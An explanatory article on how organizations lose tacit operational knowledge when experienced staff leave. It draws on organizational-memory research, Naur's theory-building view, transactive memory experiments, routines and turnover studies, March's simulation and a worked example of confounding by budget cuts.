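# Loss of tacit operational knowledge when experienced staff leave

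## What operational knowledge is and how it disappears

Operational knowledge is what people must know to keep a system running, change it safely and restore it after a failure. In a payroll office, a power station or a bank's computer center, it includes which parts depend on which, why an odd setting has to stay as it is, and whom to call at night. Some of it is written in manuals, but much of it is known only to the people who do the work. When they resign, retire or lose their jobs, their employer may find that it can no longer do something it did last year. Archivists have an older term, *institutional memory*, for the unwritten part, and the Society of American Archivists' entry on it emphasizes the stories that explain why people made certain decisions.

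Researchers and engineers disagree about how much of this knowledge leaves with people and how much stays in routines, code and records. They also disagree about how often its loss, rather than old equipment or a lack of funding, explains a failure. A newer dispute is whether AI will recover such knowledge, speed up the decline of human understanding, or hold knowledge that an organization would lose if it lost the AI.

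Tacit knowledge is knowledge a person uses but has not put into words, and perhaps cannot. Explicit knowledge is recorded in a form another person can use without the author's help. A note reading "fixed, same as Tuesday" does not qualify, because someone who was away on Tuesday cannot use it. Software researchers often use "tacit" more broadly, for nearly anything undocumented. *Code Digital Twin* (Peng and Wang, 2025) includes the dependencies between parts of a program and the reasons behind its design, which developers could often write down but seldom do. *Hivemind* (2026) points to ordinary causes for leaving knowledge unrecorded, such as lack of time; secrecy is rarely the reason.

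Much operational knowledge concerns coupling, where a change or failure in one part of a system affects another. Couplings can surprise even the experts who run the system. In 2017 engineers from Etsy, IBM and the stock exchange IEX met researchers from Ohio State University to compare three recent breakdowns. SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA*, the report of that meeting, describes one in which even the simplest command typed on a server took minutes to finish. A downstream log processor had slowed, so the server's log messages backed up, and an auditing tool that copied every typed command to the log made each command wait. The engineers considered a downstream source only late in their search.

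### Where an organization keeps what it knows

Turnover is the departure of staff and their replacement by others. Its effects are hard to predict because an organization keeps knowledge in its routines, tools and files as well as in its people. Organizational memory is the term for all the places where an organization keeps what it has learned. The standard list of these places comes from a 1991 article by the management scholars James Walsh and Gerardo Ungson. Anderson and Sun (2010), in *What have scholars retrieved from Walsh and Ungson (1991)?*, found more than 300 later articles that cited it. Walsh and Ungson defined organizational memory as stored information from an organization's history that bears on present decisions, in a passage quoted in *How do organizations remember?* (Fiedler and Welpe, 2010). They named five storage places inside the organization and one outside it, which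 *A Literature Review on Organizational Memory from 1991 to 2021* (Florescu and Ispas, 2022) describes with examples.

| Storage place | What it covers | Illustration from computer operations |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | What members remember and believe | An engineer remembers which server must start first |
| Culture | Shared language, symbols and stories | The team still tells the story of a bad outage |
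| Transformations | Processes, procedures, rules and systems | The order in which the nightly jobs run |
| Structure | Roles within the organization | One administrator must approve database changes |
| Ecology | The physical workplace | Operators sit within earshot of the network team |
| External archives | Former employees, partners, consultancies, competitors | The supplier's technician who installed the system |

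The list leaves out internal archives such as databases and paper files. Ackerman and Halverson's *Considering an Organization's Memory* attributes this omission to oversight. The omission is serious for computer operations, because program code, configuration files, repair tickets and chat logs hold much of what a team has learned. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Technology Is Not Enough* points out that an organization can also build a lesson into a work process or the design of a product. Its staff then have less to remember.

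In another respect, the list may be too broad. Florescu and Ispas argue that a place belongs to an organization's memory only if the organization can reach it when needed. This excludes most competitors and, in their view, nearly every dismissed employee. The principle is sound, but they apply it a little too strictly to former employees, who may well still answer questions.

Walsh and Ungson cited no empirical studies, and nearly twenty years later Fiedler and Welpe still found very few tests of the idea. Ackerman and Halverson studied a company's telephone hotline for personnel questions over 18 months and analyzed a single call about a missing eye-care benefit. Within the first few exchanges, the agent had used the telephone system, a call-tracking program, the employee phone list, a benefits database, a scrap of paper and her own short-term memory. Her mental work was largely knowing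 which of these to use next. If she had left, the records would have stayed, but her successor would still have had to learn when to use each one. Much the same is true of a team's shared sense of who knows what, which researchers call transactive memory.

### An invented example: the nightly payment job

In a hypothetical case, a company pays its suppliers with a program that starts at 2:00 every night. Before sending any money, the program reads a file listing suppliers that have changed banks. Another team, supplier records, produces this file at about 1:30, but neither team has documented that the program depends on it. If the new file has not arrived, the program reads the previous night's file, which has the same name, and gives no error message.

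One night the file arrives at 2:40. The job runs on the old file, and a few dozen payments go to closed accounts. Ruth, an engineer on the payments team, spends most of a day tracing the problem and discovers that the job depends on the export. She messages Tom in supplier records, who tells her that the export has grown and will often finish after 2:30 from now on. Ruth moves the payment job to 3:30 as a stopgap.

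The stopgap works, so it stays. New colleagues learn that the job starts at 3:30, but not why. Twice somebody proposes an earlier start, and Ruth talks them out of it in a minute or two. Her incident ticket reads "job rerun, payments corrected", because she has another problem to deal with and nobody asks her for more. Two years later she leaves for another employer. Her handover notes cover eleven systems but omit the 3:30 start, which she no longer thinks needs explaining.

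Nothing goes wrong for seven months, until Ruth's successor tidies the night schedule. He sees ninety idle minutes before the payment job and no recorded reason for them. The finance department would like its figures sooner, so he moves the job back to 2:00. His afternoon test passes because the new file has always arrived by then. That night the job reads the old file and finishes without an error.

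Most of the payments arrive, but two days later the bank starts returning the others. The team suspects the bank, then a software update from the same week. Tom has retired, and his replacement correctly confirms that the export ran as usual. Another day and a half passes before someone compares the times on two files.

After Ruth left, the 3:30 start remained in the schedule, among what Walsh and Ungson call transformations, and it protected the payments for seven months. The reason for it was lost, though, and a rule is easy to discard when people don't know why it exists. *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) treats this as a distinct kind of loss, in which people no longer understand why a protocol works or when to apply it.

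The successor thought he was clearing away a useless habit, which organizations do sometimes need to do. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Managing Organizational Forgetting* sorts forgetting by whether it is accidental or intentional, and by whether the knowledge is entrenched or new. Accidental loss of entrenched knowledge is memory decay, and accidental loss of new knowledge is failure to capture. Intentionally discarding entrenched knowledge is unlearning, and keeping new, unwanted practices from taking hold is avoiding bad habits. Usage varies, and *Organizational forgetting Part I* (Mariano, Casey and Olivera, 2020) found the literature fragmented. Broekema reserves "organizational forgetting" for unintended loss, which usefully leaves "unlearning" for the deliberate kind. In the payment job, the company failed to capture what Ruth learned on the day of the first incident, and her successor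 later unlearned a precaution he took for a leftover.

Real engineers describe several of the same steps. *Learning From Software Failures* (Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with ten engineers in the flight software department of a national space research center, where one would expect careful records. Half of them said that the department does not document lessons from failures. All ten named the same senior colleague as the person to ask. Six said that knowledge of past failures is lost when developers leave. One of the six, whose senior colleague left soon after she joined, said that "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds." The study covers only one department, and two of the ten engineers were also its co-authors. The interviews record what engineers believe about lost knowledge, not how many failures it caused.

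### Why nothing gives warning

During those seven months the payment run looked exactly as it had when Ruth was there. People notice the loss of a skill immediately if they need it every day, but Ruth's knowledge mattered only when somebody wanted to move the job or when the file went astray, and neither happened until the schedule change. The team could not tell from a successful run whether anyone understood it. Broekema notes more generally that forgetting becomes most prominent when people must retain a lesson for a long time without using it.

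In the three breakdowns in the STELLA report, the weaknesses had existed for weeks or months before a minor event or a nearly normal operating condition triggered them. Testing is of limited help because a team tests for the dependencies it suspects.

Sometimes nobody ever had the knowledge. *How much did that outage cost?*, a post on the software blog Surfing Complexity, discusses Chaos Monkey, a tool that randomly shuts down running servers so that engineers can check that their services survive. A program may have a fault that appears only after a server has run for a long time. Chaos Monkey's frequent restarts keep the fault from appearing, so the program comes to depend on them without anyone knowing. If managers then switch off the tool and halt new releases as a precaution, the fault can surface.

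Some losses become visible sooner. SNAFUcatchers judge that without constant attention from engineers, many internet platforms would stop working within days, and all of them within a year. They offer no measurements to support this, and they are describing what would happen if all the engineers were absent, rather than if one left.

### Preventing failures and shortening them

Ruth knew that the job must not start before the file arrives, and that knowledge prevented failures. She also knew that returned payments to suppliers with new bank accounts are a sign of an old file, and that Tom was the person to ask. Knowing these two things would have shortened a failure once it had begun.

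An organization can lose either preventive or diagnostic knowledge and keep the other. If the company had programmed the job to wait for the new file, it could have kept that protection after Ruth left. But if the export had failed altogether one night, payments would have been held up while the team worked out what the job was waiting for. Losing preventive knowledge should cause more failures, especially after changes, while losing diagnostic knowledge makes failures last longer, which a simple count of outages will miss.

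The senior engineer at the space center told Anandayuvaraj and colleagues about a project manager who called him in tears because a satellite would not start. He immediately recognized the failure, for which a fix had existed for three months. His knowledge could shorten the search for the cause, but it reached the project too late to prevent the failure.

### The attribution test

Blaming a failure on lost knowledge requires showing that someone held the relevant knowledge, that this person left, and that having the knowledge would have prevented or shortened the failure. After a bad outage, somebody usually remarks that the people who understood the system have gone, but this can be true without explaining the outage.

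Evidence that someone held the knowledge must date from before the departure, such as a message, a code comment or the record of an earlier repair. It isn't enough to assume that somebody must have known. SNAFUcatchers use the term "dark debt" for weaknesses that arise from interactions nobody could recognize until a failure exposed them, and in such cases there was no knowledge to lose when someone left. In the payment case, the schedule's change log shows that Ruth moved the job after the first incident, and the chat records show that she asked Tom about the file. These records prove that she knew, but they didn't help her successor, who had no reason to look for them.

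Personnel records show when someone left, but an investigator must also ask whether anyone who stayed knew the same thing, and whether the person who left could still be reached. The satellite failure does not count as a loss through departure, because the engineer who knew the answer was still in his post. Ruth and Tom, by contrast, had both left. If Tom had still worked there and remembered, the company would still have had the knowledge, and its mistake would have been not asking him.

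The third part is the hardest because it concerns something that did not happen. SNAFUcatchers warn of hindsight bias, since a connection looks obvious once a breakdown has exposed it. Better evidence is how the person handled similar occasions, whether colleagues would have consulted them, and whether what they knew was still true when the failure happened. Ruth had twice stopped an earlier start, so she would probably have prevented this one if her successor had mentioned his plan. The case that she would have shortened the failure is stronger, because she had seen the same symptom before and the export still finished late.

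The invented case therefore passes, so the lost knowledge was a cause of the failure, but not the only one. SNAFUcatchers found no single root cause in any of their three breakdowns; each came from a combination of weaknesses. The payment program would also have been safe if it had rejected old files, and a manager with a limited budget might sensibly have paid for that fix before paying to keep Ruth.

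## The view that the knowledge leaves with the people

After Ruth left, the company in the payment example still had its program, its schedule and her incident ticket, and lacked only her understanding of them. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur would have expected this loss to cause trouble. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce an understanding of how a program deals with some part of the world, and that the code and its documentation are secondary. He called this understanding a theory and thought it "inextricably bound to human beings."

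### A program as a theory in its builders' heads

Naur took his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In that sense, people have a theory of an activity if they can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can say what each part corresponds to in the outside world, explain why it is the way it is, and see how to fit a new requirement into the existing design. Ruth had a small theory of the payment job, which let her judge in a minute or two whether a proposed change was safe.

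Documents can hold some of what programmers know about a program, but Naur argued that they can never hold all of it. To change a program well, a programmer has to notice when a new requirement resembles something the program already does. People notice such resemblances much as they recognize a face or a tune, without criteria they could state, so they cannot hand the skill to a successor as a set of rules. Ryle made a related argument about skill in general. A person can follow rules well or badly, so if all skill consisted of following rules, people would need further rules to follow the first ones well, and so on without end.

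Naur offered two cases, which he knew from his own experience or from people directly involved. In one, a group of programmers had written a compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions a computer can run. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger programming language on a different computer. The second group had the full annotated code, much written design discussion, and a contract for advice from the original programmers. In several major instances, it still proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. The patches would have ruined the design's power and simplicity. The original programmers saw this instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure.

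With that advice, the second group got the compiler it wanted. The lasting damage came after other programmers in the same organization took the compiler over without guidance from the original group. About ten years later, a member of the original group learned that the compiler's original structure was still visible, but that shapeless additions of many kinds had made that structure entirely ineffective.

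Naur's other case, which is closer to daily operations, is a system of about 200,000 lines sold for monitoring industrial production. The supplier's fault-finders had worked on it full time for several years, starting while it was still being designed. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated code, and could not think of any further document that would help them. The programmers who ran particular installations had the documentation and full guidance from the supplier, but they regularly got stuck and asked the fault-finders for help. The cause was usually something they had misunderstood in the documentation, which the fault-finders could easily clear up.

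Naur also described programs as living and dying. A program is alive while a team that has its theory controls the changes to it, and it dies when that team breaks up. A dead program may still run and give useful results, as the payment job did for seven months. Its death becomes apparent when someone asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. To keep a program alive, newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as a music student works with a teacher. Naur called it "strictly impossible" to rebuild a theory from documentation alone, and he advised organizations to discard a dead program's code and let the new team solve the problem afresh.

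This goes further than his argument supports. If nobody can state the criteria for a resemblance, a newcomer can't learn them from a list, but may still be able to learn them without the people who left. Physics students learn to see a pendulum as a case of Newton's laws partly by working through textbook problems, and a programmer can learn a good deal by changing a program and watching what breaks. *Holding A Theory*, by codepoetics, similarly replies to Naur that people can learn part of a program's theory from the program itself. Naur also softened the claim almost at once. He thought a new team would nearly always start with some knowledge of the original theory, and he warned that a revival would be costly and might produce a different theory. That weaker claim is more plausible, and it is still worrying for operations. Ruth's successor, for example, had a theory of the night schedule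 that differed from hers in one detail.

The cases are anecdotes about unnamed organizations. Nobody compared the compiler with a similar one whose authors had stayed, and ten years of additions can damage a program's structure even if its authors never leave. The design reviews are better evidence, because both groups had the same documents and looked at the same proposals, but only the original programmers saw what was wrong.

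### What the photocopier technicians told each other

Naur's experts had known their systems since the design stage, but many people maintain systems that somebody else designed. The anthropologist Julian Orr studied one such group, the technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. According to a history published by Books in Progress, Xerox's research center in Palo Alto hired Orr in 1979 to provide technical support for two machines it was developing. By 1984 he was studying the company's service technicians, and his book *Talking About Machines* appeared in 1996.

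Orr found that the technicians solved their most baffling problems by discussing them and telling each other "war stories" about how they had dealt with earlier faults. A technician might know many facts about a faulty copier without seeing how they fit together. According to a summary of the book on the website For Work / Against Work, diagnosis meant building those facts into a coherent description of the machine. That description then became a story that other technicians could use, even if they had not seen the repair and no manual covered the fault. Such stories were their main way of keeping up with new developments.

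Some of the technicians' knowledge was about customers. Orr wrote that their job was to "maintain a triangular relationship between the technicians, their customers, and their machines," a passage quoted in Geiger's review of the book, *Talking About Machines by Julian Orr* (2008). According to Books in Progress, what the technicians did all day was "grotesquely different" from what Xerox thought they did. A company that misunderstands the work this badly can't estimate what it will lose when it cuts staff.

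Orr's study supports a different version of the view from Naur's. Technicians who constantly tell each other what they have learned can lose a member and keep most of the stories, so the employer loses the knowledge when it disperses the group or removes the occasions for its members to talk. In *Ten Years of Talking About Machines* (2006), Orr stressed that the learning, the stories and the community all come from the work and make no sense apart from it. If so, a collection of old stories would be a poor substitute for the group, since new machines and new faults keep producing new stories. But Orr's study is evidence only of where the knowledge was while the technicians were there, and any claim about what happens after they leave is an inference from it.

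### Knowing who knows what

Stories spread knowledge among people who do the same job. In a team of specialists, each member relies on knowledge that only a colleague has. The psychologist Daniel Wegner named this arrangement transactive memory and first studied it in couples. In one experiment, Wegner and colleagues gave a memory task to 118 people in close relationships, pairing some with their own partner and others with a stranger. Without instructions on how to divide the task, the real couples remembered more than the strangers. When the experimenters told each pair who should remember which kind of item, the couples did worse than the strangers. The instructions seem to have interfered with the couples' existing, unspoken division of labor.

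Wegner compared a group's memory to a network of computers. In 1995 Wegner described three processes that it depends on:

- **Directory updating:** members learn who knows what, and correct this as people change. Ruth found out that Tom understood the export.
- **Information allocation:** new information goes to the person whose subject it is. If a colleague on the payments team hears that the export format will change, she tells Tom and need not remember it herself.
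- **Retrieval coordination:** someone who needs a fact works out how to find it from what they know about their colleagues. When payments come back from the bank, Ruth asks Tom first.

This saves effort only if the members trust one another's knowledge. If Ruth had doubted Tom's explanation of the late export, she would have had to investigate it herself. Researchers looking for transactive memory in a work group therefore check whether the members specialize, trust what the others know, and coordinate well.

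In the best-known experiment on work groups, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) taught people to assemble a radio, training some in groups and others individually. A week later, everyone had to recall the procedure and build a radio in same-gender groups of three. People who had trained together stayed together, and those who had trained alone were put with strangers. The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. From videotapes of the groups at work, the researchers concluded that group training had helped mainly by building transactive memory.

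People who have already met may also be more at ease with each other, and the videotapes can't fully rule out that explanation. Still, the newly formed groups are a fair model of a department after a reorganization. The group does worse work even though every member has been trained and nobody has left with knowledge that the others lack.

Remembering together can also hinder recall. Weldon and Bellinger (1997), in *Collective Memory*, asked people to recall pictures and words either alone or in groups. The groups recalled more than one person did, but less than the pooled answers of the same number of people working alone. One explanation is that people disrupt each other's ways of searching their memories. A research review described in Neuroscience News' *Group Work Can Harm Memory* found that friends and relatives do better together than strangers because they tend to develop complementary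 methods. That fits Wegner's account, in which the benefit comes from an arrangement people build over time. Argote and Ren (2012) likewise conclude that transactive memory is hard to develop quickly and grows mainly through working together and team training.

### Why one departure can cost more than that person knew

Suppose Ruth has left but Tom has not retired. Tom, in supplier records, could still explain the late export in a sentence. Ruth's successor would probably never have asked him, because nothing the successor had seen connected the payment job with supplier records. The organization still has the knowledge, but the payments team no longer knows whom to ask for it. Tom, in turn, may not think of anyone in payments to tell if the export slows down again.

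This complicates the attribution test, which also has to count Ruth's knowledge that Tom was the person to ask about the export. That knowledge left with her, so an investigator who asked only whether someone on the staff still knew about the export would wrongly conclude that her departure did no harm.

In a team of *n* people, each member needs an idea of what the other *n* − 1 know, so the team's combined directory has *n*(*n* − 1) entries. Replacing one person invalidates 2(*n* − 1) of these, because colleagues' entries about the leaver no longer apply and the newcomer has to form new entries about each colleague. That is 2/*n* of the total, or half the entries in a team of four and a twentieth in a team of forty. This rough count assumes that all entries matter equally, but they seldom do. At the space research center, losing the senior colleague whom every interviewed engineer named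 would have cut the department's most heavily used route to knowledge.

*The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory* (Argote, Aven and Kush, 2018) summarizes a 2007 test of partial replacement by Lewis and colleagues. Groups in which one member had been replaced did worse than both groups that stayed the same and groups whose membership had changed completely. The remaining members tended to ignore what the newcomer contributed and expected that person to fill the leaver's role. In effect, they were still relying on their old understanding of who knew what, while a completely new group has no such understanding to mislead it.

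This experiment is weak evidence against Naur's view that losing the whole team is the worst case, because a laboratory task is short enough for a completely new group to learn from scratch. The experiment mostly measures how well people coordinate, whereas a completely new team at a bank takes over decades of code that it did not write. If anything, the result fits Naur's advice that a new team should start afresh, although few banks could afford to follow it.

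Argote and colleagues asked whether the harm also depends on how a group communicates. They gave 109 four-person groups a programming task in an unfamiliar graphical tool, then a short task inventing new features. Each member had special information about one component. In some groups all members could message each other, while in others three members could message only the fourth. After 30 minutes of practice, the researchers replaced one member in some of the groups. The newcomer received the same training and special information as the person who left, so the group lost that person's practice and experience of working with the others.

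| Result | Everyone can message everyone | All messages go through one member |
|---|---|---|
| Transactive memory score, stable group | 55.1 | 50.9 |
| Transactive memory score, one member replaced | 52.4 | 52.9 |
| Estimated change in errors after replacement | +0.7 | −1.6 |
| Estimated change in workable new features | −1.3 | +1.4 |

Replacement was associated with worse results in fully connected groups and better results in centralized ones. This contrast is statistically significant, but the rise of 0.7 errors in the fully connected groups is not significant on its own and could easily be due to chance. The researchers' explanation is that a newcomer to a centralized group can see at once how it works, and that its members sent the newcomer a larger share of their messages. In fully connected groups, members had adapted to one another in ways an outsider could not see.

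The experiment by Argote and colleagues does not show that a company is safe if everything goes through one person. They compare the central member of a group to a software architect, but the central member in their experiment had held the role for half an hour, and an architect who has held it for ten years is much harder to replace. The experiment does show that turnover need not hurt a group, especially when the work rewards new ideas. Arrow and McGrath (1993), in *Membership Matters*, followed 22 small groups over time and found that those with a temporary guest or with spontaneous changes such as absences performed better. An absence is useful in operations because colleagues find out what they can't do without the missing person while they can still ask.

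### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these experiments used groups of three or four people who worked together for about an hour. By the count above, groups this small exaggerate the disruption that one replacement would cause in a larger team. The experiments also understate it, because people who have known each other for half an hour have built up very little to lose, while an operations team may have built up ten years' worth. The laboratory results don't show which error is larger.

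Studies of real teams provide some evidence on whether transactive memory improves performance. *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (Austin, 2003) examined established groups that would go on working together. Its measure combined how much the members knew, how far they specialized, whether they agreed on who knew what, and whether they were right. Lewis and Herndon (2011) include it among the laboratory and field studies that they say have consistently linked transactive memory with better performance. In field studies, though, better performance may be partly the cause of transactive memory, since successful teams are more likely to stay together and get to know one another.

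Real teams may also have less complete knowledge of who knows what than the theory suggests. In *A Social Relations Analysis of Transactive Memory in Groups*, Ross (2011) studied engineering project groups and found only partial support for the idea that members agree on who the experts are. A defender of the view could readily accept this, because if few people know whom to ask about a given subject, the team has less shared memory to lose, but each of those people is harder to do without.

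More important for operations, the experimental groups needed their knowledge within hours or days, while Ruth's was not needed for seven months. *Transactive Memory Systems, Learning, and Learning Transfer* (Lewis, Lange and Gillis, 2005) provides the closest experimental evidence. It found that groups with an established transactive memory and experience of two related tasks were more likely to grasp the principles behind the tasks. A team facing a failure it has never seen needs that kind of understanding, and a newly assembled team would presumably have less of it. But the experiment did not involve waiting half a year for a rare event.

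None of this work measures how much knowledge an organization loses when people leave, which would take records of output over months or years. It also doesn't establish how much a determined employer could have written down beforehand. Even in Naur's own compiler case, the knowledge remained within reach, because the second group got what it needed from the original programmers under a contract, without employing them. The compiler deteriorated under people who had no such arrangement. An employer that can still call its former staff has lost less than Naur's talk of death implies, at least while they remember the system and are willing to answer.

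## The rival views that routines keep the knowledge and that neglect causes the failures

Most organizations keep working long after the people who set them up have gone. Airlines still service their planes and tax offices still send out bills, though hardly anyone on the staff was there thirty years ago. If understanding were lost when a team broke up, as Naur thought, this would be hard to explain. One rival view is that routines, job structure, tools and machines preserve most know-how, so people can come and go. Another is that when systems do fail after staff leave, the causes are deferred maintenance, tight budgets and poor testing.

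### How a routine can outlast the people in it

The economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter set out the classic version of the routines view in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They use "routine" to mean any regular pattern of behavior in an organization, from running a machine to hiring a clerk. They argued that organizations "remember by doing," meaning that they store operational knowledge mainly by using it. Each person needs to know only their own part and the signals that call for it, such as a form arriving or a light coming on.

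New staff also learn a job from the colleagues who pass them work and receive work from them. In an accounts office, a new clerk who forwards an invoice without an order number will get it back within the hour, because the next clerk can't process it. After a few weeks, the new clerk does the job much as their predecessor did, even if the predecessor left no notes.

This is a better answer to Naur than fuller manuals, because it does not rely on documents. A skill that nobody can describe may outlast everyone who now has it, as long as the work continues and newcomers arrive a few at a time. By the same reasoning, knowledge that nobody uses will fade, as the reason for the payment job's 3:30 start did. Nelson and Winter also recognized the danger to an organization when only one member has an important skill or piece of knowledge.

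### Evidence from groups, shops and a car plant

If routines carry knowledge, turnover should do less harm where the work has more structure. Rao and Argote tested this in a laboratory experiment (*Organizational Learning and Forgetting*, 2006). Groups repeated a production task, and the researchers replaced members in some of them. Highly structured groups had specialized roles and set procedures, while loosely structured groups had to organize themselves. Turnover hurt the loosely structured groups more. Argote and colleagues likewise note that the roles in their centralized groups did not depend on the abilities of particular members.

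In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance*, Ton and Huckman (2008) analyzed 48 months of turnover data from a retail chain's American stores. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. The effect depended on "process conformance," meaning how far managers insisted on the company's prescribed way of doing each task. Higher turnover had a pronounced negative effect on performance where managers tolerated deviations, but no negative effect where they insisted on the prescribed way.

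Managers were not randomly assigned to stores, and those who enforce procedures may also be better at hiring and training. Ton and Huckman limit their advice to work that consists of repeating known tasks. Much of computer operations fits that description, including backups, password resets and routine updates, but tracing a fault that no one has seen before does not.

Even strong procedures seem to protect against the effects of turnover only up to a point. *Linking turnover to organizational performance* (2019) followed 30 divisions of a single agency and found that, for tasks with many prescribed rules, performance was best at a moderate level of turnover and lower on either side. Who leaves also matters. University of Arkansas' *Attention CEOs* describes a study of 38 outlets of a restaurant chain. In outlets with little turnover, losing an employee through whom many colleagues communicated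 did far more damage than losing someone on the edge of the group. An average over all departures can therefore make turnover look harmless even when a few departures do serious damage.

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) provides the most striking evidence for the routines view. The researchers tracked defects car by car at a plant that had begun making new models. Defects fell by roughly two-thirds in the first eight weeks, as workers found problems and the plant corrected them. When a second shift started work, its defect rate quickly matched that of the existing shift. If the improvement had consisted mainly of the first shift's skill, the new shift should have repeated much of the early learning. Levitt and colleagues conclude that the workers were important for discovering improvements but did not retain most of the resulting knowledge themselves.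 They consider this consistent with the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity, which could turn one worker's discovery into a change that everyone used.

This is strong evidence that an organization can move knowledge out of people's heads within weeks. It is weaker evidence about what happens when people leave, because the first shift still worked in the same building, along with the supervisors and engineers who had made the corrections. An assembly line also repeats each operation hundreds of times a day, so missing knowledge soon shows up as a defect, whereas the payment job needed Ruth's knowledge only about once a year.

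Recent meta-analyses, which pool many earlier studies, imply that groups often neutralize the harm from turnover, according to *An Examination of Whether and How Prevention Climate Alters the Influence*. The paper suggests that groups adapt less well where the climate emphasizes avoiding mistakes and costs, because members then see turnover as a threat. That should worry operations managers, whose teams have good reason to care about avoiding mistakes.

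### March's model, in which turnover can help

A defender of routines can go further and argue that some turnover improves them. The organization theorist James March built a small simulation in which this happens. March (1991), in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, called an organization's official beliefs its code. Members learn from the code, and the code in turn takes on beliefs from the better-informed members. The rules are:

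- Reality consists of *m* facts, each with a true value of + or −. March used *m* = 30.
- Each of *n* = 50 members believes +, − or 0 (no opinion) about each fact. These beliefs start at random, so a member is right about ten facts on average. The code starts at 0 on every fact.
- In each period, wherever the code has an opinion that differs from a member's, the member adopts it with probability *p*₁. A high *p*₁ means that newcomers quickly come to think as the organization does.
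- The code changes only in response to members who are right about more facts than it is. If most of them disagree with the code on a fact, it changes to their view with probability 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^*k*. Here *k* is the number of them who disagree with the code minus the number who agree.
- In each period, each member leaves with probability *p*₃, and a newcomer with random beliefs takes the place.

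An example with three members and five facts is enough to show the mechanism. Suppose the true value of every fact is +. The numbers in brackets are counts of correct beliefs.

| Stage | Code | Ann | Ben | Third member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 0 0 0 (0) | + + + − + (4) | + + − − + (3) | Cal: − + + − − (2) |
| The code adopts majority views | + + + − + (4) | + + + − + (4) | + + − − + (3) | Cal: − + + − − (2) |
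| Members adopt the code | + + + − + (4) | + + + − + (4) | + + + − + (4) | Cal: + + + − + (4) |
| Dee replaces Cal | + + + − + (4) | + + + − + (4) | + + + − + (4) | Dee: + − 0 + − (2) |
| Dee adopts most of the code | + + + − + (4) | + + + − + (4) | + + + − + (4) | Dee: + + + + + (5) |
| The code adopts Dee's fourth belief | + + + + + (5) | + + + − + (4) | + + + − + (4) | Dee: + + + + + (5) |

At the start each of the three members has more correct beliefs than the code, so all three influence it. With *p*₂ = 0.5 and *k* = 3, each of the code's beliefs changes with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 0.875, and in this run all five change. By the third row everyone agrees, but they are all wrong about the fourth fact. Without turnover they would stay wrong forever, because no member would have more correct beliefs than the code.

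Dee arrives knowing only half as much as Cal did when he left, so at first her beliefs don't change the code. She becomes useful once she has learned the three things the organization can teach her but still holds her own correct view on the one thing it has wrong. If *p*₁ = 0.9, the chance of this in her first period is 0.9³ × 0.1, or about 7%. Her view then enters the code with probability 0.5, and Ann and Ben can learn it afterward. Most newcomers won't improve the code this way, but in a large organization with steady hiring, a few will.

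March ran each version of the full model 80 times. When members learned quickly from the code, moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods but lowered the average member's knowledge, because newcomers know less than the people they replace. March also gave each fact about the world a 2% chance of reversing in each period. Without turnover, members and code converged on the same beliefs, nothing corrected those beliefs as the facts changed, and their accuracy eventually fell to the level of chance. Replacing a tenth of the members each period kept the code moderately accurate.

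The benefit of turnover disappears if members learn slowly from the code, because they leave before the code has gained much from them. It also shrinks if the organization hires people who already share its beliefs. A later simulation, *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, also found that low turnover helps and that it offsets the harm from overly fast socialization. In *Adding interpersonal learning and tacit knowledge to March's exploration-exploitation model*, Calantone, Zhao and Miller (2006) let members learn directly from each other and included tacit knowledge that no code can pass on. They report that their results both extend and qualify March's conclusions.

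The main difficulty in applying March's model to operations is its assumption that old-timers are easy to replace because the code already contains nearly everything they know. Ruth was an old-timer whose most valuable knowledge had never entered the code, which is the situation in dispute. The model also treats facts as independent, whereas in a coupled system one wrong belief can undo several right ones. Errors in the model only lower a score. Ruth's successor brought a fresh view of the schedule, as Dee might have, and the company learned that he was wrong when payments began to bounce. The model shows convincingly that turnover can improve what an organization knows, but it gives no reason to expect that turnover improves the knowledge that prevents rare failures.

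### The case for blaming neglect

Defenders of the neglect view can accept everything Naur wrote about programmers and still deny that departures explain many failures. They argue that systems fail because organizations put off replacing old equipment, skip tests and run with no spare capacity. A well-kept system has automatic checks and a tested way to undo a bad change, so ordinary staff can run it. If only one veteran can keep a system going, its owner has already neglected it, and the veteran's skill has been hiding that neglect. The payment program's missing check for old files is a small example of such neglect.

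Cutting staff can also cause harm without any loss of knowledge. If a team of six becomes a team of three, it responds to alerts more slowly and postpones more upkeep, even if the three know everything the six knew. Sourcing Innovation's *Empirical Proof that Layoffs Kill Profits* (2009) summarizes a Harvard Business School working paper that followed a chain of more than 260 stores for four years. Stores with too few, overworked employees followed the company's processes less well, which led to unhappier customers and lower profits. The post's title claims more than an observational study can prove, but the finding complicates the case for routines. Ton and Huckman found that following procedures protects stores from the effects of turnover, and here thin staffing reduced how well employees followed them. A company that cuts staff because it trusts its procedures may leave the remaining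 employees too little time to follow them.

People may also be too quick to blame failures on departures. Colleagues are more likely to remember an engineer leaving than a test that was never written. Former employees like to think they were indispensable, and managers may find it easier to blame a resignation than to explain years of postponed upgrades.

A budget cut can cause both departures and failures, so the two occur together even if neither causes the other, a problem known as confounding. Suppose that half of 100 departments have their budgets cut, and that these departments do less maintenance and are more likely to lose senior staff. If the chance of a serious failure is 30% after a cut and 10% without one, whether or not senior staff leave, failures would still be more common on average in the departments that lost them.

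| | Lost senior staff | Kept senior staff |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cut | 40 departments, 12 failures | 10 departments, 3 failures |
| Budget intact | 10 departments, 1 failure | 40 departments, 4 failures |
| All departments | 50 departments, 13 failures (26%) | 50 departments, 7 failures (14%) |

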